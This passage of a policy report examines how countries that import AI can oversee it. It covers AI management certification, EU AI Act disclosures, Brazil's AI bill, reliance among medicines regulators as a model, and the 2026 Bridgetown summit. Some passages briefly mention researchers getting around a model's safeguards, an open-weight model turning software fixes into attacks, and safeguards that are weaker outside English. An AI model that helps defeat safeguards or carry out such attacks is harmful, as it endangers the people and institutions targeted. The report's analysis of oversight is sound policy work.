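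Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the case when they write that the new safety institutes have no tools for the harms of AI already in use. The International Network's joint exercises found unsafe answers in Swahili and agents that mishandled sensitive information, and both could hurt people now. But the testers worked on models and simulated tools, so they could not have found a welfare office that refuses to correct an error.

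The reply to Orembo is that a model can put a country at risk even if the country never deploys it. A criminal abroad can use a capable model, such as the open-weight one that turned Firefox fixes into attacks, to break into a tax office in Lusaka that has never bought any AI. An audit of the tax office's own algorithms would not detect this risk. Orembo accepts much of this. She calls the frontier risks "legitimate concerns" and says Kenya needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. Like Wiaterek and colleagues, she also proposes a regional institute.

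The dispute is therefore mostly about what scarce staff should work on first. Britain and the United States will test whether leading models can help with weapons and hacking whether or not Kenya does, though they may not share all the results. Nobody abroad is likely to check whether a Kenyan welfare system has confused two families, and local staff have the languages and the access to clinics and offices needed to do so. A small team has good reason to spend most of its time on systems already in use, but it would still need someone who follows foreign warnings about new models and can reach the national emergency team when a warning matters.

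## Standards that travel faster than the ability to check them

A standard sets out in writing what specialists think an organisation or product should do, so that people without their training can demand it. Any ministry can ask a supplier for a certificate, though few ever order an audit. Standards appeal to governments with few evaluators, and they are cheap to adopt. This helps to explain why standards came first and control over deployment last in the World Internet Conference's assessment.

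### How a standard reaches an importing country

Companies often adopt a foreign standard to keep access to a market. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people in Asia, Latin America and Africa who work in AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. One of them said that in developing countries, mainly companies with international clients do this work, and they do it because of laws in rich countries, such as the EU's AI Act. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, since few of these countries have AI developers of their own to create demand.

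Contracts spread a standard further, because a large buyer can require it of its suppliers, who then require it of theirs. ISO 9001, the best-known management standard, covers quality and had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). A health ministry could likewise require suppliers to meet an AI standard in its next tender.

Governments also copy the laws of larger jurisdictions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the worldwide spread of European rules the Brussels effect. Copying saves drafting time, and foreign suppliers already know the rules. Standards also spread through aid, because advisers tend to recommend what they know from home. Developing countries help each other too. *News Updates February 2026* (2026) lists a capacity-building programme that NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, held for its counterpart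 in Mauritius.

A tender clause can take effect within weeks, and a copied law within a year or two. Training people to tell whether a supplier complies usually takes longer.

### The chain behind a certificate

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Certification involves four kinds of organisation.

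| Organisation | What it does | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC |
| Certification body | Audits an organisation against the standard and issues the certificate | BSI in Britain, SanCert in South Africa |
| Accreditation body | Checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial | UKAS in Britain, NABCB in India |
| International arrangement | Lets accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so that a certificate counts abroad | Global ACI, successor to two older bodies |

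Auditing AI management takes some knowledge of AI, so certifiers have their own standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies (ISO, 2025). The 31-page document costs 159 Swiss francs.

A buyer who cannot judge an AI supplier can rely on the certifier, a buyer who does not know the certifier can rely on the accreditor, and so on up the chain. The buyer is left with clerical checks that one careful official could finish in an afternoon. NABCB's *News Updates May 2026* (2026) advises customers to check that the certifier is accredited, that they can verify the certificate through an official channel, and that it gives a scope, a number and a period of validity.

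International recognition also lets a country use certificates without having its own certifier or accreditor. Even Saudi Arabia's national standards body, which uses AI to validate data in its laboratories, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a British company, BSI.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An organisation that wants the certificate has to set up an AI management system, a set of policies, responsibilities and routines that it follows and keeps improving. It has to assess the risks of its AI and, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains, the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. An annex lists controls on policy, roles, data, transparency, the life cycle of systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

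The standard leaves the definition of acceptable risk to the context, the contract or the law, so two companies with very different ideas of what is acceptable could both pass. A certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and adds that the standard for certifiers is explicit about this. NABCB forbids the use of its symbol on products or packaging for the same reason.

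Certifying the organisation makes sense for two reasons. ISO and IEC wrote the standard for hospitals and banks that use AI as well as for the companies that build it, and no single test would suit them all. A company may also replace its model several times during a certificate's three-year term, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

Suppose the supplier of the nurses' assistant shows the health ministry a certificate. The ministry learns that the supplier has made specific people responsible for AI risks and has some procedure for dealing with the foreign developer whose model it uses. It does not learn whether the assistant gives safe advice on fever. The ministry should also check the scope, because the certificate may cover a different product or office.

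The same limit applies to frontier developers. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but no government could have learned from the certificate whether researchers would find a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was the question behind the US order of June 2026.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not even satisfy the regulators whose rules led the company to seek it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. European standards bodies are still drafting the harmonised ones, partly from ISO texts, so a certified exporter will have done much of the work of meeting them but will not get the presumption. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also warns that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance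 with the Act.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes joint certification, with one certificate for the management system and another for the product. The proposal addresses the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, but the product certificate requires people who can test AI, whom importing countries lack. An intermediate option is the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a detailed questionnaire for assessing a single application step by step. A ministry could send parts of it to a supplier, but it would still need someone who could understand the answers.

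### Where the certifiers are

Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024 and 2025, and evidence on adoption is thin, according to *LAAF* (2026). The best-documented certifiers are in rich countries. In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation for the standard to BSI. In March 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited by all three of the British, Dutch and American bodies (BSI, 2026). *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's accreditor had approved its first certifier by September 2025. A year later, the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

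Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote in July 2026 that nearly all the accreditors, certifiers and certified organisations were in the Global North, and that documented uptake was minimal in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

India is the furthest ahead of the developing countries for which much information is available. By the end of May 2026, it had 69 certification bodies with NABCB accreditation for at least one management standard. NABCB was promoting AI as an opportunity for them, but none of the four accreditations it granted that month was for AI. In the January edition of its *Accreditation Criteria for AIMS* (2026), NABCB still told certifiers to use the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 until the final version came out, although it had come out six months earlier, which suggests how hard it is to keep up. By May, NABCB was citing the final version.

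Indian companies can get certified without waiting for an Indian accreditor. KPMG (2025) listed its Indian member firm among those already certified in December 2025. In August 2026 the American accreditor IAS (2026) approved GMSQuest Certifications Private Limited, whose name suggests it is South Asian, for ISO/IEC 42001.

The clearest African example comes from South Africa, where the cybersecurity company Snode (2026) announced in July 2026 that SanCert had certified it, and said it was among the first in the country to be certified. Elsewhere, the certifiers may be the constraint. One of Dias's interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work, and that people do not yet understand the standard well.

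Uptake could still rise quickly where companies are used to buying certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows 95,007 ISO 9001 certificates in India and 18,536 in Brazil, about 6 and 1 per cent of the world total. The survey for 2025 covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, so annual comparisons should be possible from next year. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, but companies can also buy them from unaccredited ones, and an official who does not check the certifier's accreditation will not notice the difference.

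The rarity of certificates in Africa does little direct harm to oversight, because a certificate reveals so little about a model. It matters more as a sign that product certification is far away. If certifiers lack the staff to audit paperwork about AI, they are unlikely to have people who can test a model.

### What Europe's rules produce

The AI Act regulates models more directly, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models also have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed measures for meeting these duties. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show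 that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

| Information | Who gets it in Europe | What an importing country can get |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing by right |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it | Those companies | Perhaps a copy, through a local supplier that also sells in Europe |
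| Summary of the training content | Everyone | The same summary |
| Safety framework, and a report on each of the most capable models with its risks, test results and safeguards | The AI Office | A shortened version, where the developer publishes one |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |

The most useful documents stay with regulators in Brussels. The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. But the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. A small country could ask for such an agreement, perhaps jointly with its neighbours. Most governments have the lawyers and diplomats to negotiate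 one, but the country would also need to keep the information secret and have someone who could read a model report critically.

Companies apply some of the measures they take in Europe to users elsewhere, but not all. A developer that tests a model before release and trains it to refuse dangerous requests usually sells the same model everywhere, so a user in Nairobi benefits from work that European law may have encouraged. Legal rights and reporting duties do not carry over in this way. A company that must report a serious incident to the AI Office has no duty under European law to report it to Kenya.

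Companies can also treat regions differently. For example, some models reached the EU and Britain late or not at all. There is little direct evidence on whether safeguards differ by region, but an importing country could collect some by sending the same few hundred prompts from home and from a server in Europe and comparing the responses.

The same safeguards would still leave gaps, because the Code mainly covers the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These risks matter to every country, but a developer could carry out all the required tests without asking its model any medical questions in Swahili.

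### Brazil's bill and its budget

Brazil has gone further than most importing countries in following the European model. Its Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the bill was still a proposal when Dias described it in February 2026. Like the AI Act, it sorts systems by risk and requires risk and impact assessments. It would also let the AI regulator and sector regulators accredit professional assessors and promote good practice in certification. The bill matters because Brazil accounts for 5.8 per cent of visitors to ChatGPT, the third-largest share after the United States and India.

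Dias puts Brazil's initial allocation for trust and safety at about $7 million, against $65 million for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. At the British institute's cost per technical specialist, the Brazilian sum would pay for about eight specialists for a year. Brazil's lower salaries would allow for more, but they would have to cover a country of more than 200 million people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than half of one per cent of Brazil's national AI plan, worth about $4.25 billion up to 2028, is for oversight and governance. That is at most $21 million over several years.

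Staff numbers are more encouraging. Under the Senate's text, the national data protection authority would coordinate AI oversight, and a presidential measure created 200 specialist posts there in September 2025. But those specialists also have to enforce the data protection law and new rules on children's safety online, and the posts will take time to fill. If the bill passes in its present form, Brazil will probably be able to collect impact assessments well before it can examine many of them, an example of what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing.

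Foreign pressure is a further risk. Dias notes that the AI Act's application to overseas companies provoked tariff threats, and that most developing economies could not withstand similar pressure, especially if they depend on aid. Brazil is larger than most and could perhaps resist. A smaller country that copied the same law might be unable to enforce it even with enough inspectors.

### Written expertise or mimicry

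Critics sometimes underestimate the case for adopting standards early. A good standard gives an official who has never examined a model a list of sensible questions, such as who is responsible for the system and what happens when it fails. Certification lets a country use a foreign auditor's skills for a few days, at the supplier's expense, instead of employing an auditor for years. Officials who read risk assessments every week may also learn from them, so a standard could help a regulator learn faster as well as compensate for slow learning.

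The objection is that a requirement is useful only if somebody notices when a company fails to meet it. Any clerk can check that an impact assessment exists, but judging whether it is honest takes the prior knowledge that the standard was supposed to replace. If regulators accept any document with the right title, companies will learn to produce such documents with little effort. The result would be isomorphic mimicry, in which the regulator copies the form of a working law and companies copy the form of compliance.

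International standards can also have the wrong content for the countries that adopt them. Dias gives the example of a well-known test for bias in question answering, which covers race, religion, disability and other characteristics but not caste. Indian evaluators had to adapt it heavily or write their own. Strict professional requirements could also put local assessors out of business, because many lack internationally recognised credentials. Work would then go to foreign firms that know less about the country.

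The argument therefore depends on whether anything outside the paperwork can reveal errors in it. A regulator can arrange such a check without much expertise. It could pick one certified product in ten and have nurses, teachers or loan officers ask it fifty realistic questions. If certified products did no better than uncertified ones, the regulator would know that the certificate meant little. Without such a check, the number of certificates could grow for years with no effect on nurses or borrowers.

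### What a small regulator can take from Dias's proposals

Dias recommends that developing countries decide what needs assurance, choose suitable methods, build capacity, set criteria and cooperate internationally. When resources are scarce, Dias would prioritise critical uses such as health care, education, energy and finance. Dias also favours organisational assurance, meaning checks on how a company manages AI, as "low-hanging fruit". Assurance firms and technology companies, including Eticas and Microsoft, advised on the report, and both have reasons to like voluntary checks on procedure. Most of the advice is still sound, but it suits some regulators better than others.

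| Proposal | What it involves | For a team of about five |
|---|---|---|
| National AI risk assessment | Workshops and research with affected people and local experts | Start with one sector, as a full assessment could occupy the team for a year |
| National list of qualities and risks to check | Sorting risks by type and importance | Borrow one, since MIT's free repository already holds more than 1,600 risks |
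| Organisational assurance | Certificates or questionnaires for suppliers | Put it in purchase contracts, as a minimum |
| Tests in local languages | Adapting open test sets with native speakers | Highest priority, with a university or civil society group |
| Large general benchmarks | Running many models through many tasks | Leave it to others |
| National accreditation of assessors | Staff who can judge certifiers | Too early, so accept recognised foreign accreditation |

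The advice on benchmarks reflects the money and computing needed to run them. One run of Stanford's HELM, which scores 30 models on seven measures, required $38,001 in fees for closed models and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips for open ones. Stanford publishes the results, so a small regulator would gain little by repeating the work.

Tests in local languages are different because nobody else is likely to do them. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society organisation, brought together social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse. They produced more than 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex crimes, starting from an international safety benchmark. The participants supplied knowledge of the subject, which a regulator can find in its own country. The International Network's guidance, published after Dias's report, explains how to run a ready-made test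 and check the automatic grades.

The suggestion that governments prioritise organisational practices where testing models is difficult needs more caution. It is reasonable as a temporary arrangement, but testing will always be difficult, so the arrangement could easily become permanent. A ministry can guard against this by requiring both organisational practices and model testing from the first contract, even if the test is crude.

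Dias also advises policymakers to ensure that national accreditation bodies can accredit domestic assurance organisations. That makes sense for India, with its 69 certifiers, and possibly for Brazil. A country with a dozen AI suppliers would not have enough work for such a body, and the body's staff would lose their skills between cases. The country would do better to accept internationally recognised certificates, though these would give it less information than medicines regulators get when they rely on a foreign authority's assessment report.

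System-level testing is worth copying on a small scale. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations deploying AI in ten industries with 16 specialist testing firms to see how well finished products worked in context. A ministry buying the nurses' assistant could ask each bidder to bring an independent tester and submit the results with its offer. The bidders would pay for the testing, and the ministry's staff could compare several reports on the same problem, which would teach them more easily than a single report. The ministry should choose the questions and keep some secret, because a bidder that pays the tester benefits from easy ones.

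## How medicines regulators rely on one another's assessments

Medicines are the best-documented case of governments regulating imports they cannot fully test themselves. A country with no drug industry and few pharmacologists still has to decide whether a new HIV medicine can be sold. Many countries now use regulatory reliance, which means they base a national decision on another authority's assessment but remain responsible for the decision.

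The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators from 1 to 4. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, and level 4 an advanced one that keeps improving. In December 2025, 62 of the 194 member states were at level 3 or above, or on a list of trusted authorities, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Mozambique reached level 3 in August 2026 (WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*), bringing the total to at least 63 states, or about 32 per cent.

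The share of regulators with adequate capacity seems to be growing slowly. WHO estimated that it was 30 per cent in 2018 (Brennan 2019, *WHO Lays Out Five-Year Regulatory Action Plan*), although that figure came from surveys and is only roughly comparable with the current one. Six countries reached level 3 from 2023 to 2025. At two a year, the remaining 131 would need about 65 years, so most of them have to regulate with the staff they have.

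### One assessment and many decisions

WHO runs a service called prequalification for products that poorer countries need, such as vaccines and medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer sends in its data, assessors examine them, and inspectors check the factories. WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, and nearly 1,750 products are now prequalified or have an emergency listing. Large buyers such as the Global Fund, Gavi and UNICEF use the results to decide what to buy.

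Many of the assessors come from the countries that use the service. WHO's group for assessing finished medicines has 31 members from 20 countries, 15 of them African. An assessor from Burundi or Zambia works through the same data as colleagues from Canada and Germany, then takes that experience home.

A second service, the collaborative registration procedure, passes the assessment on to national regulators. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* describes how it works for medicines that a trusted foreign authority has already approved:

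1. The company applies to several national regulators at about the same time, with the same technical data.
2. Everyone involved exchanges letters promising confidentiality.
3. Each national regulator receives the detailed assessment and inspection reports, which the public does not see in full.
4. The regulator checks that the product on offer is the same one that the foreign authority approved.
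5. It reviews the reports within 90 days and makes its own decision.

By the end of 2025, 69 national authorities and the Caribbean Community had joined the version of the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines. All versions together produced 198 national registrations that year and 1,712 since 2013.

Regulators also need to know whose assessments to trust. They used to rely on an informal category of "stringent" authorities. In 2022 WHO began replacing it with a performance-based list of authorities that meet what WHO (2025) calls the highest international standards. By the end of 2025 the list had 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. A new group of independent experts advises on whether the evidence supports each listing or level. In July 2026 WHO (2026) published a provisional list for medical devices and reminded readers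 that ultimate responsibility stays with whoever relies on it.

### Joint reviews in Africa

Regulators can also assess medicines jointly instead of relying on another regulator's assessment. In October 2013 the heads of the medicines agencies in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a joint review scheme called ZaZiBoNa. According to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*, the agencies had long backlogs, kept losing staff and could not assess some kinds of product. They signed memoranda of understanding and began with WHO's help. Assessors from several countries review an application together and make a recommendation, and each country then decides for itself. By 2025 the scheme, which now covers more of southern Africa, had recommended 211 products, and a similar scheme in East Africa had recommended 158.

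The African Union created the African Medicines Agency in 2019 to coordinate these regional schemes. At the end of 2025 the agency was still being set up, and WHO was helping ten technical committees prepare to move into it. By then, a continent-wide pilot review had recommended 12 products. Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt new medical regulatory strategy* reported that in August 2026 African health ministers adopted a ten-year strategy that includes more joint assessment and support for the agency. Continental cooperation began in 2009, so an African AI safety institute on the same model might take well over a decade to mature.

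The weak point of joint reviews is the national registration that follows, because a shared assessment saves much less time if the application then joins each country's ordinary queue. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and documents. Eight described delays in national registration after a joint recommendation, and seven described weak or non-binding reliance. Twelve reported shortages of staff, money or skill, and 12 reported large differences in ability between regulators.

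### Faster approvals and uncertain gains in skill

Medicines have traditionally taken four to seven years to register in poorer countries, compared with one to two in rich ones, according to *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia*. Namibia had more than 700 applications waiting at one point between 2011 and 2014. Relying on other regulators' assessments has usually shortened the wait, though by very different amounts.

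| Case | With reliance or joint review | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, South Africa | 446 days | 619 days for a full review |
| Main technical review of generics, South Africa | 122 days | 272 days for a full review |
| East African joint review, median | 259 days | 553 days earlier in the scheme |
| New use of a cancer drug, Thailand | 3 months | 12 months as standard |
| New use of a cancer drug, Nigeria | 7 months | 3 months as standard |

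*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* compares applications to South Africa's regulator that went through a shortened review with others that got a full one. For the quality data on new medicines, the shortened review took 159 fewer days. The regulator saved 88 of those days, and the companies saved the other 71 by answering questions faster. Some of the gain may have little to do with reliance, because applications that a foreign authority has already approved may be in better order.

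The cancer drug figures come from a pilot in 19 countries, whose regulators had all received the application by early October 2024. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* reports that 15 countries had approved the new use by May 2025. Nigeria saved no time, although WHO rates its regulator at level 3. Zambia, whose regulator has not reached level 3, approved the HIV medicine lenacapavir in November 2025 after 12 working days. These two cases suggest that a country's procedures can matter as much as its regulator's WHO level, though lenacapavir was also an unusually high priority. In 2025 national regulators met the 90-day target for only 53 per cent of prequalified products, down from 69 per cent in 2024. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* found that even with reliance, most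 medicines still reach other countries well after the United States, the European Union and Japan.

There is much less evidence that regulators become more skilled. The number of states at level 3 in WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt, rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025). Ethiopia and Mozambique have since reached that level. Ten assessors from a pool set up for the African Medicines Agency also work on WHO's prequalification. But these countries received training, advice and money at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reading other authorities' reports. WHO trained 1,978 people in 2025 and tracked their attendance and satisfaction, but had not yet systematically measured whether the courses worked.

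### The same design for a frontier model

Frontier models reach most importing countries without needing approval, so relying on another regulator's assessment would not make them available sooner there. The value of reliance for AI would come from what the regulator learns, which is the effect that the medicines evidence measures least well.

The obvious candidates for a trusted assessor are Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI in the United States and the EU's AI Office, but no outside body checks their competence or independence as WHO checks drug regulators. The International Network could set up such reviews among its members. It could also copy WHO's mixed teams, so that an evaluator from Kenya, for example, would help test a new model in London as well as assess its Swahili.

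The ministry would need the full report, because a summary saying that a model passed would be nearly useless to it. It needs to see which questions the testers asked, in which languages, with which safeguards on, and where the model failed. Confidentiality letters could protect the developer's secrets, as they do for drug companies. AI reports carry an extra danger, because a leaked description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals immediately. Assessors could keep the details of weapons and hacking tests in a separate volume, since the nurses' ministry has little use for them.

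The ministry needs proof that the model in use is the one assessed. This is easy for an open-weight model, because the assessor can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model file, and anyone can check that their copy produces the same code. A hosted model is harder to verify because the ministry never sees the file. The developer would have to declare the exact version and safeguards behind the service and give notice of changes. The ministry could check this by asking the same questions at intervals, but it would detect only large changes. If the assistant gave safe answers to 85 per cent of 300 questions in March, a score anywhere from about 79 to 91 per cent in September could be due to chance.

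*Local follow-up.* Medicines regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval, and 182 countries take part in a WHO programme that collects reports of side effects, but participation is very uneven. The African region has roughly 15 per cent of the world's people but sent 2.6 per cent of the reports in 2025 (82,059 of 3.2 million). A similar programme for AI would probably have the same weakness unless ministries made reporting very easy for nurses. Follow-up also matters more for AI, because a model's safeguards can be weaker in Swahili than in English, while a tablet contains the same drug everywhere.

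### Where the comparison breaks

Drug companies cooperate with reliance because they generally can't sell a medicine legally until the national regulator registers it. To get registered, they apply, hand over their data and consent to sharing it. Few importing countries require anything similar for a general-purpose AI model, so a developer has little reason to let a foreign ministry read its test reports. Buyers could apply some of this pressure, as the Global Fund and UNICEF do for medicines. If several health ministries bought AI assistants together, they could demand the reports as a condition of sale.

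Medicines assessments are also slow compared with frontier AI releases. WHO allows 270 days for its part of a full assessment of a medicine, and national regulators have 90 more. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had a newer version by 10 September, 93 days later. Even if the foreign report had been ready on the day of release, a regulator that took its full 90 days would have finished just as its decision went out of date. Developers can adjust a hosted model's safeguards even more often.

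Medicines also change after approval, for example when a manufacturer moves a factory or alters an ingredient. WHO sorts changes to prequalified medicines by importance and aims to respond within 90 days to a major change, 60 to a minor one and 45 to one that only needs notification. An AI assessor could similarly treat a new model as a major change and a new filter setting as a minor one, and repeat only the tests that the change might affect. The response times would have to be much shorter, though. With reliance, regulators in WHO's pilots approved most changes within six months, down from several years, but that would still be far too slow for AI.

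Assessors of medicines also have agreed pass marks. The amount of drug a generic tablet delivers to the blood must normally fall between 80 and 125 per cent of the original's, within a set margin of error. Regulators in Harare and Tokyo can both use that rule. There is no agreed limit on the share of dangerous answers an AI assistant for nurses may give, and the certificates companies get for managing AI well leave the definition of acceptable risk to others. Until there is an agreed limit, a foreign assessor can supply measurements, but the ministry must still judge whether the results are good enough.

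The last difference is who does the assessing. A small drug regulator can choose among 41 listed authorities and WHO, which belongs to all its member states. Very few bodies get early access to frontier models, and the most experienced are in the United States, where many of the developers are, or in Britain, a close US ally. When the White House stopped new models from reaching Britain's institute for 17 days in September 2026, any country relying on British reports would also have gone without assessments of those models.

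### Proposals to borrow from other fields

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, which also produced the 24-country assessment. It looks for lessons in nuclear safety, climate science, trade and health, and recommends a system centred on the United Nations. It draws on WHO's International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report outbreaks that could cross borders. An equivalent for AI would help importing countries, because Kenya, for example, has no right to be told about a serious incident that a developer reports in Brussels.

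The proposal takes binding dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization. A country that lost access to a model because of another government's order could then bring a complaint. The trade system is a discouraging precedent, however, because its appeals body stopped working at the end of 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. An AI tribunal would depend on the consent of the large states whose decisions it judged.

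Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, 2025) prefer the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into its help with nuclear technology. A developer or donor could likewise include evaluation in every AI project it supports.

Medicines regulators in southern Africa began relying on one another's assessments with four agency heads and a set of memoranda, and all these proposals are more ambitious than that. Neighbouring countries that use the same AI assistant could sign similar memoranda without waiting for a treaty, and divide the work by language and clinical topic.

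### Whether every country needs evaluators

Malawi is not expected to rerun the trials of an HIV medicine before approving it, and a similar argument can be made for AI. If a few institutes find a model's dangerous faults before release and the developer fixes them, users everywhere benefit, including those whose governments did nothing. On this view, poorer countries should spend their money on something else. Copying Britain's institute in 190 countries would cost about £12.5 billion a year and require 19,000 technical specialists, who would mostly repeat one another's tests.

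This argument is strong for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with making a weapon. But it depends on every producer taking the same care. Foreign tests of Claude do not protect anyone from an open-weight model that refuses no hacking tasks. The argument also depends on developers being able to finish safety work before release, but an AI assistant for nurses can fail because of the local language, the clinic's equipment or a product that a local company built on the model.

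Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan illustrate the importance of local knowledge with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They blame the failure on neglect of local risks. One power station is weak evidence about software, but the results of the Network's language tests fit their broader claim that general frameworks often miss dangers specific to the place of use.

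The other drawback is dependence, even when the assessor is a well-intentioned international body. After the aid cuts of 2025, WHO's medicines department lost 35 experienced staff. WHO itself regards prequalification as a temporary division of labour, and plans a long transition to national and regional regulators that can do the work.

A country could therefore leave the most dangerous and expensive tests to others and still need a few people of its own. If five models were in wide use, each with four new versions a year, and one person took two weeks to read each foreign report and two more to run local checks, the work would take 80 weeks a year, or slightly less than two full-time posts. Almost any government could afford this, but one resignation would halve the team. The southern African regulators set up ZaZiBoNa partly because they kept losing staff.

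## Offers of training, computing power and money

Almost any government could afford two evaluators, but it would also have to find people with the right background, give them computers and models to practise on, and pay them for longer than an aid project usually lasts. In 2026 the United Nations, China and several non-profit organisations offered to help with parts of this. Most of their announcements were requests or plans, and few came with money.

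### What Barbados and the UN wanted

Prime Minister Mia Mottley and UN Secretary-General António Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News preview, listed expected guests including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, company leaders, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers had planned for about 150 people, but 谭 (2026) reported more than 250 in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda.

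Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained the purpose by saying that many importing countries can neither test models developed elsewhere nor prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. By that count, at least three-quarters of the roughly 25 low-income countries have no such team.

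Guterres wanted governments to agree on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for every country to put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation.

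Guterres had given his main reason in July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he argued that when countries align on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology" (Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)). The International Network's exercises support only part of this. An agreed method would save a small country from designing its own, but safeguards in those exercises were often weaker outside English, so someone still has to run the test locally. Guterres seems to accept this, since he also wants every country to be able to check whether AI works safely in local conditions.

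The one-year deadline will be hard to meet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the appeal. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is an obvious place to continue, but Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first one had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Delegations new to the subject would have only months to influence a text their governments would then have to carry out.

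Participants also emphasised different things. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), Finland's transport and communications ministry summarised the main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits. The ministry linked the summit to a Finnish and Norwegian call, signed by 32 states and the European Commission, for control of frontier models. Mottley stressed capacity, arguing that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and regulate AI systems.

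### Requests and funded commitments

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua reported no amount for the investment or the GPU pools.

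| Offer or request | Amount announced | Stage by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in the Global South | None | Request in the Call to Action |
| Shared regional pools of GPUs | None | Proposal by summit participants |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Target of $3 billion | Proposal by Guterres |
| UN-supported network of training centres | None | More than 20 countries had nominated centres |
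| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | 38 founding members, ratified by China |
| Computing for British research on AI safety | $250 million over five years | Commitment by Nvidia |

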